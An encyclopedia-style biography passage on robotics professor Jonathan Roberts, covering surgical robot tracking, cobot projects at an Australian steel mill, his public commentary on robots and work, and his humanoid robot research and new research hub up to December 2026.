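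The markers are outside the leg, but the surgeon needs to locate points inside it. A CT scan measures the offset q from a marker to a point on the bone, such as the centre of the hip joint. Earlier research had put the accuracy of such measurements at 0.3 mm. Because the bone is rigid, q stays the same relative to the marker's frame when the leg moves. The computer can then place the point in the room with the same formula as the Zebedee mapper, p = x + R q, where x is now the marker's position and R is the rotation of its frame. This is easier than mapping a building because the computer can work out x and R from markers that the cameras track directly.

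To measure the gap in the knee, the computer calculates the position of one point on the thigh bone and one on the shin bone. It subtracts one position from the other and expresses the difference along the thigh bone's axes, which separates the width of the gap from any sideways or forward sliding. The same calculation gives the position of the arthroscope's tip inside the knee.

The frames have to be very stiff for this to work. If a frame tilts by one degree undetected, the estimated position of a point 200 mm away is off by 3.5 mm. To keep that error below a millimetre, the tilt has to stay under about 0.3 degrees.

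Strydom and colleagues claimed sub-millimetre accuracy, but their tracking equipment was not ready for use in an operating theatre. They also had to drill two pins into a bone to hold each leg frame. Surgeons already do this in some knee operations, but in an arthroscopy it would add an injury to a procedure chosen mainly for its small cuts. Markers on the boot that connects the foot to the robot could replace the frame on the shin bone, but the thigh would still need a frame.

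According to QUT's *Robotic assistants for knee surgery*, Roberts and his colleagues showed that a robotic assistant could build three-dimensional models of the joint, follow the surgeon's instruments with the camera and position the knee. They wanted to inspire companies to build such systems at clinical scale, so the assistant was a demonstration and, unlike the mining loader, had not become a product.

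### Design, performance and the ARM Hub

While the medical team was growing, Roberts also built up QUT's work in design robotics with his colleague Jared Donovan. QUT groups design robotics with medical and performance robotics, as fields that involve interaction with people. Performance robotics brings robots into the arts, and the arts company Chamber Made has a profile of Roberts on its website. ISEA Archives' *Jonathan Roberts* also lists him among the people at ISEA2024, a symposium on electronic art.

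His post at the ARM Hub, which helps manufacturers adopt robots and related technology, was closer to industry. ARM Hub's *Experts* lists Roberts as Technical Director, alongside Donovan and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and mechanical engineering. He held the post by November 2021, when Exaptec's *Let's talk robotics with Professor Jonathan Roberts* (2021) introduced him with that title. His published biographies don't describe his duties, so it is hard to tell how much of the hub's technical work he directed himself.

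### A centre for cobots

In July 2020 QUT announced that Roberts would head an ARC training centre for collaborative robotics in manufacturing. The centre started in August 2021 and is now called the Australian Cobotics Centre, after cobots, robots built to share a workspace with people.

A conventional factory robot can move fast and hit hard, so companies usually put it in a cage and stop it when someone enters. A collaborative robot, or cobot, needs much less guarding because it has sensors, an automatic stop and limits on the force it can apply, but it is usually weaker and slower. These features don't make every job safe, since even a gentle arm is dangerous if it is holding a hot steel bar. UTS Tech Lab, at one of the centre's partner universities, warned in its project description *NSW Government* that the risks of people and cobots working together were poorly understood.

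QUT's partners were the University of Technology Sydney, Swinburne University of Technology and a group of manufacturers. QUT's *Training centre to focus on human-robot interaction* (2020) set out a five-year term and five research programmes:

- biomimetic cobots, which imitate living things;
- human-robot interaction;
- the design of socio-technical systems, meaning the robot together with the people and organisation around it;
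- quality assurance and compliance;
- the human-robot workforce.

Roberts said the centre would help Australian manufacturers compete globally and attract workers with digital skills. Most of the programmes suit this aim because they deal with people and organisations as much as with machines. Roberts was linked to the first programme. Crawford joined the human-robot interaction programme in 2023. That programme is quite directly connected with surgery, because a robot that holds a patient's leg also shares a workspace with people.

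### Short bars in a steel mill

The centre's first project was at the Sydney mill of InfraBuild, an Australian steel manufacturer. The mill makes bars in many shapes and sizes, and some come out too short. Workers on 12-hour rotating shifts had to spot these hot, heavy, fast-moving "shorts" on a conveyor and throw them off by hand. The Australian Cobotics Centre (2022), which names Roberts as a member of the project team, said that available machines could not handle so many kinds of bar.

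The team divided the job into finding the short bar and taking it off a moving belt. Over six months, the engineers tested possible solutions on a full-size working replica of the conveyor, where an industrial robot picked up and moved bars. InfraBuild wanted to keep its existing plant and have the option of returning to manual work if the robot failed. Both requirements favoured a cobot, which leaves room for a person to take over.

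By February 2024 the team had shown that a lightweight cobot could remove bars. Sensors at the mill had recorded short bars for several months, and the researchers used the footage to develop detection software, according to the Australian Cobotics Centre (2024).

The next test took place in the working factory. Two cameras filmed the conveyor, and the software marked the start and end of each bar, calculated its length and drew a red box around any bar that was too short. The cobot then followed the short bar and pointed at it with a laser. The Australian Cobotics Centre (2025) called this its first live cobot demonstration in a factory.

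The cobot did not take the bar off the belt in that test. In December 2022, InfraBuild (2022) had described the project as a cobot on the production line that would "automatically detect and remove short bars". More than two years later, detection and removal had each worked, but the centre still called the factory trial a proof of concept. Its account of the trial included no count of missed bars or false alarms. InfraBuild found the cameras useful even without the robot because they could help workers spot short bars faster. However, workers would still have their hands near hot steel, and InfraBuild had named safety as the main reason for the project.

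Roberts was also on a team that studied how InfraBuild stacks steel coils. Uneven layers waste material and stop production. The team's pilot began in July 2024 and used cameras to find the start and end of a coil and track how its layers built up. The Australian Cobotics Centre's *Dynamic Motion and Vision-Based Study of Steel Coil Raking* describes this as the first of three stages. The later stages were to add software to judge the stacking and robots to correct it.

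### What he told the public about robots and work

Roberts was speaking about robots and employment well before the cobotics centre. In April 2015 Siegel (2015) shared a video of him on Robohub under the title *QUT's Jonathan Roberts lectures on future of work and realword medical robotics*. In their slides, Roberts and Crawford ask whether we will still need surgeons, and answer "Yes!" They also claim that patients, doctors and hospitals are slow to adopt robots, but that a robot can quickly become the standard way of working once they accept it.

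In *Six ways robots are used today that you probably didn't know about* (2019), written for The Conversation, Roberts argued that the robot revolution was already happening and that most people hadn't noticed. He defined a robot as a machine that moves, or has moving parts, and makes basic decisions while interacting with the world. A robot vacuum cleaner meets this definition, but a washing machine does not, because it only runs the cycle its owner selects. His examples included machines that photograph every grain of rice and sort it with a jet of air, cranes that move containers around ports, and mobile robots in Amazon's warehouses.

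The argument depends a good deal on how he defines a robot. Someone who expects a robot to have arms or wheels might call the rice sorter an ordinary machine with a camera. Still, the examples support his point that automatic decisions had already spread through food production and transport. Several, such as the rice sorter and the warehouse robots, work in places arranged to suit them, so they don't show that robots were ready for less orderly workplaces.

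By 2021 he was talking more about the people who work with the machines. In a podcast, he and Nicci Rossouw of the robotics company Exaptec agreed that "It's easy to buy a robot, but what do you do with it?" In its summary of the podcast, the Australian Cobotics Centre (2021) argues that workers should take part in the design because they are the experts in their own jobs. A worker might know, for instance, that one repetitive movement causes most of the pain, and that removing it would almost eliminate the risk of injury. The Centre also argues that if companies use cobots in the right way, workers develop more interesting skills, companies become more efficient, and technology firms grow.

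The design advice is sound, since InfraBuild's need to switch back to manual work at its steel mill helped decide which robot to use. The claim that everyone wins is less certain. The Australian Cobotics Centre expected InfraBuild's workers to operate the cobot instead of throwing bars, which would be a better job. But it also listed lower fixed costs among the company's reasons for taking part. If those savings came from employing fewer people on each shift, only the workers who stayed would benefit.

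## Humanoid robots and his present positions, 2025–2026

By 2025 Roberts was also working on humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape, usually with two legs and two arms. Their makers hope to use them for many kinds of work in many places, unlike the cobot at InfraBuild's steel mill, which did a single job beside a conveyor. That year QUT gave Roberts its Vice-Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Leadership. The Australian Cobotics Centre reported that he had championed humanoid research at the university, and praised him for mentoring engineering students and encouraging people to try new approaches even if they might fail. He also shared one of the centre's own 2025 awards with twelve other people, for a system that monitors the quality of InfraBuild's coil stacks.

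### What a human shape offers

Stairs, door handles, shelves and hand tools suit the human body. InfraBuild's engineers could set up a robot arm beside a conveyor and leave it there, but a nursing home has hundreds of doors, cupboards and beds, and a building site changes every day. The robot would have to suit the place, as in Roberts's field robotics. A humanoid could in principle walk in and use whatever is already there. It could also do several jobs, which would spread its cost.

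Alan Burden, a QUT research fellow who studies how robots fit into organisations, was not convinced. He argued that other machines already do many tasks reliably. Burden (2025) saw little logical reason for many industries to develop humanoids, and thought the human shape had more to do with people's expectations than with technical need. He still cited a projection that manufacturers would ship about 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025.

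Burden's objection is strongest in factories. Legs would add nothing to a robot that picks short bars off a conveyor all day. The case for humanoids is stronger where the tasks vary and nobody can rebuild the place around a machine, as in care and construction.

Legs also create a safety problem. A cobot can usually make itself safe by stopping, and so could the loader, but a two-legged robot stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if the power fails. A 35 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor releases about 240 joules in a fall, as much as a 10 kg sack dropped from nearly 2.5 m. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m releases about 620 joules. An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to include a way to sit or kneel down that works even when something else has broken.

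### Rehearsed demonstrations and reliable work

Humanoids can dance and do backflips. The Australian Cobotics Centre (2025) cautioned that most advanced demonstrations depend on pre-planned movements, scripted surroundings and outside help. At work, a robot has to recognise the objects around it, notice changes as they happen and adapt.

A little arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of finishing without an error is

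0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

A company can film a robot doing a job two or three times and keep the best take, so its robot might look identical on video to a much more reliable one. An employer who wants 99 clean runs out of 100 needs each step to succeed about 99.98% of the time, or one error in 5,000 steps.

Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica in *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing humanoid leads viewers to more false assumptions than a robot arm doing the same dance move. Viewers can safely assume that a person who dances can also open a door, but that assumption may not hold for a humanoid robot.

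In Times News Group's *Invasion of the bots* (2026), Roberts said that humanoids "aren't useful yet" but would be in perhaps five years and definitely in ten. His 2012 hope that drones would fetch medical samples within five or six years proved roughly right, at least in a contest. However, "definitely" is a strong word for machines that have not yet been shown to work unsupervised, and he gave no calculation behind the dates. Researchers at the Luxembourg institute LIST expect most systems to start in closely supervised pilot projects with limited tasks. According to LIST's *Are humanoid robots finally leaving the lab*, the hard problems are safety, reliability over time, understanding what people intend and fitting robots into real industrial work.

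### Walking on the Moon and watching other robots

Roberts co-authored three papers for the Australasian Conference on Robotics and Automation, held at Edith Cowan University in Western Australia from 1 to 3 December 2025. Two were about humanoid robots.

Benjamin Klein and Roberts wrote *Training Humanoid Robots to Walk in Lunar Gravity Using Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a computer improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. For walking, the usual procedure goes like this:

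1. A control program, called the policy, reads the robot's joint angles, tilt and speed of rotation, and chooses a target for each joint. It does this many times a second.
2. A simulator calculates how the robot moves as a result.
3. The robot earns points for keeping to the requested speed, and loses points for wasted effort and especially for falling.
4. A learning algorithm changes the policy slightly so that high-scoring actions become more likely, and the cycle starts again.

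The algorithm tries to raise the expected total

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes early rewards count for more. At first the simulated robot falls over almost at once. After a very large number of attempts, it may walk steadily.

Simulation suits this problem because gravity is just a number in the program. A researcher can change it from 9.81 m/s² to the Moon's 1.62 m/s² and train again. The robot does need to train again, because a gait that works on Earth can fail on the Moon. During a step, the body swings over the standing leg like an upside-down pendulum, and only gravity keeps the foot on the ground. If L is the length of the leg, the fastest possible walk is roughly

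v = √(gL).

A robot with 0.6 m legs can walk at up to 2.4 m/s on Earth but only 1 m/s on the Moon. Above that speed it leaves the ground and has to run or hop. Stopping is also harder on the Moon, because the robot's grip depends on its weight, which falls to a sixth, while its mass stays the same. From the same speed, it needs about six times the distance to stop.

A policy that works in a simulator can fail on a real robot because the robot's motors and joints never quite match the model. A lunar gait is especially hard to test because engineers on Earth can hang a robot from a rig that carries five-sixths of its weight, but its arms and legs still swing under full gravity.

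The other humanoid paper was *Robots Watching Robots* by James Matthew Young and Roberts, on pose estimation. A robot's pose is the position of its body and the angles of its joints. Pose-estimation software typically looks for key points in an image, such as the shoulders, elbows and knees, and joins them into a stick figure. The angle θ at an elbow then follows from two lines, u from the elbow to the shoulder and v from the elbow to the wrist:

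cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

This is simple if the arm lies flat to the camera. If the forearm points towards the camera, it looks short in the picture and the calculated angle is wrong, so the software needs a second view or some knowledge of the forearm's real length. Researchers developed much of this software for people. Some of it may work on humanoids, which have similar joints in similar places, although their metal and plastic limbs look different from clothed ones. A robot could then use it to predict what another robot is about to do without a data link between them. Unlike Roberts's doctoral software, which tracked hundreds of corners without identifying what they belonged to, pose estimation has to identify specific points such as the elbow.

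Sean Burgess, Braydon Pithie and Roberts wrote the third paper, *Big Robots, Small Tasks*, about a pantograph, a linkage of hinged bars that copies a movement at a different scale. With a ratio of five to one, a 10 mm movement by a large robot becomes a 2 mm movement at the tool, and a 1 mm positioning error shrinks to 0.2 mm. Any looseness in the hinges adds some error back.

### Taking QUTie out

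QUT's humanoid robot, a 130 cm tall G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, reached Brisbane in late 2025. The researchers named it QUTie. According to QUT (2026), they can program it to copy human movements such as walking, running, dancing and rolling, but it arrived as a "blank canvas" and needed months of preparation.

The team has since taken the robot on a train to the airport and had it dance along South Bank, Brisbane's riverside precinct. In May 2026 Roberts and four other professors took it to public talks in the outback towns of Longreach and Winton, then to an industry lunch in Mount Isa, where CSIRO had tested sensors for the mining loader thirty years earlier. The talks were about how people in remote places adopt technology and what they want from it. Roberts said he wanted people to think about how humanoids "should and should not be used".

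He also took QUTie to a design summit in Byron Bay run by the home builder Metricon. He told Times News Group that robots might one day help to build houses, but that he wanted designers to consider how to build a house that a robot will live in too. Because the robot was in the back seat of the car, he and his colleague Müge Belek Fialho Teixeira made a detour to Cape Byron Lighthouse, where about 20 visitors took photographs.

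The researchers watch how people react. Some approach to take a selfie and ask questions, some keep their distance, and others keep scrolling on their phones. According to Roberts, small children often get scared and hide behind a parent, while older people usually accept the robot most readily. The Australian Cobotics Centre's *QUTie Hits the Road* (2026) describes the trips as a way to learn about usability and trust outside the laboratory.

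These are impressions so far, without published counts. They raise useful questions, such as why children are frightened of a robot about their own height, but they are weaker evidence of how people would respond to humanoids at work. A stranger who enjoys a photograph with a small dancing robot may feel differently about a full-sized one that lifts a parent out of bed every morning. The people who ignore QUTie may be the most informative group, since a humanoid at work would eventually become ordinary too.

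QUT's *Rules and roles in the age of AI* describes an event where organisers gave attendees twelve traits and asked which ones a robot should have. About 77% chose empathetic and 40% agreeable, but only 20% chose assertive and 3% tall. The article also recommends that service robots let people decide whether and when to socialise with them. It takes this recommendation from a 2021 paper by Letheren, Jetten, Roberts and Donovan. The last two are evidently Jonathan Roberts and his design colleague Jared Donovan.

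In late 2026 Roberts lent a G1, presumably QUTie, and a robot dog to a party at the ARM Hub, the manufacturing organisation where he is technical director. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ARM Hub robot block party draws guests to Brisbane* that more than 50 guests came and many drove a robot for the first time. The hub's chief executive, Cori Stewart, said the experience made robotics less daunting. It probably did, but a person was making the decisions, which is much easier to arrange than having a humanoid work alone.

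### A research hub for humanoids at work

On 29 October 2026 QUT announced that it would lead the ARC Research Hub for Safe and Ethical Humanoid Robot Implementation and Adoption, with Roberts as director. According to QUT's *Our strengths*, the hub will study the safe and ethical use of humanoids in Australian workplaces, with a A$5 million grant from the ARC. Its total funding is more than A$9 million. The hub will work on care, construction and manufacturing, and its partners include CSIRO.

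The grant is typical for the scheme. The Australian Research Council's *$82.5 million awarded for 17 new Research Hubs and Training Centres* implies an average of about A$4.9 million each. According to the council, such grants go to organisations, not individual researchers, and the research is meant to benefit industry partners.

Roberts believes that humanoids should support people rather than replace them, and that evidence should guide how workplaces use them. Whether they support or replace people is partly outside his control. Researchers can design a robot to carry materials for a builder, but the employer decides whether the builder then gets more interesting work or the site hires fewer people. Penny Williams of the Australian Cobotics Centre, who studies work, discussed related issues in a 2026 conference talk that covered job quality, workers' say in decisions, regulation and ethical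 adoption (Australian Cobotics Centre, 2026).

Safety is a more immediate concern. Two researchers, Hundt and Mansouri, told STV News that humanoids are not yet safe enough for use in public (*'Discrimination, violence and unlawful actions'*). Hundt compared the danger to that of cars and thought regulating the robots' AI systems could manage it. QUTie's outings don't quite contradict this, because the robot is small and its outings are short, with researchers alongside. A robot on a ward or a building site would be near people for whole shifts, often with nobody watching it.

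Humanoid robots raise the hardest questions in care. They need cameras to find their way, so they will film bedrooms and bathrooms if they work there. In SMBtech's *Robot Abuse*, Professor Sparrow of Monash University asked who would control this intimate data, and whether robot companions might leave people more isolated. Hale (2026) reported in *People are warming up to robots at work* that support for workplace robots was growing, but that people had little trust in them for jobs that need empathy. Roberts's own example for aged care was domestic chores. A robot that does the laundry still has a camera, but it can leave conversation to the staff.

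To address these problems, the hub plans to study safe and ethical use in the workplaces where they would arise. By early December, only five weeks had passed since the hub was announced. Useful results would include how often a humanoid fails or falls in a normal week, how many hours staff work before and after it arrives, and which recordings leave the building. The hub may also face a conflict. Its name includes "adoption" and its funding scheme exists to help industry, but its research will sometimes show that a workplace should not use a humanoid, or that a cheaper machine on wheels would do.

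### Posts as of December 2026

Roberts's QUT profile does not list the new hub and still names him director of the Australian Cobotics Centre. The ARC gave that centre about A$5 million over five years, according to QUT (2022). The centre started in August 2021, so the five years would have ended in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the ARC extended the term. QUT's *Our strengths*, which carries news up to 17 November 2026, still describes the centre as active, so it was probably still running then, although universities often leave old descriptions online.

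| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Professor in Robotics, QUT | Since 2014 |
| Director, ARC Research Hub for Safe and Ethical Humanoid Robot Implementation and Adoption | Announced October 2026 |
| Director, Australian Cobotics Centre | Since 2021; original term due to end in 2026, present status unclear |
| Technical Director, ARM Hub | Since November 2021 or earlier |
| Chief Investigator, QUT Centre for Robotics | On his current profile; start date unclear |
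| Chief Investigator, QUT Centre for Biomedical Technologies | On his current profile; start date unclear |
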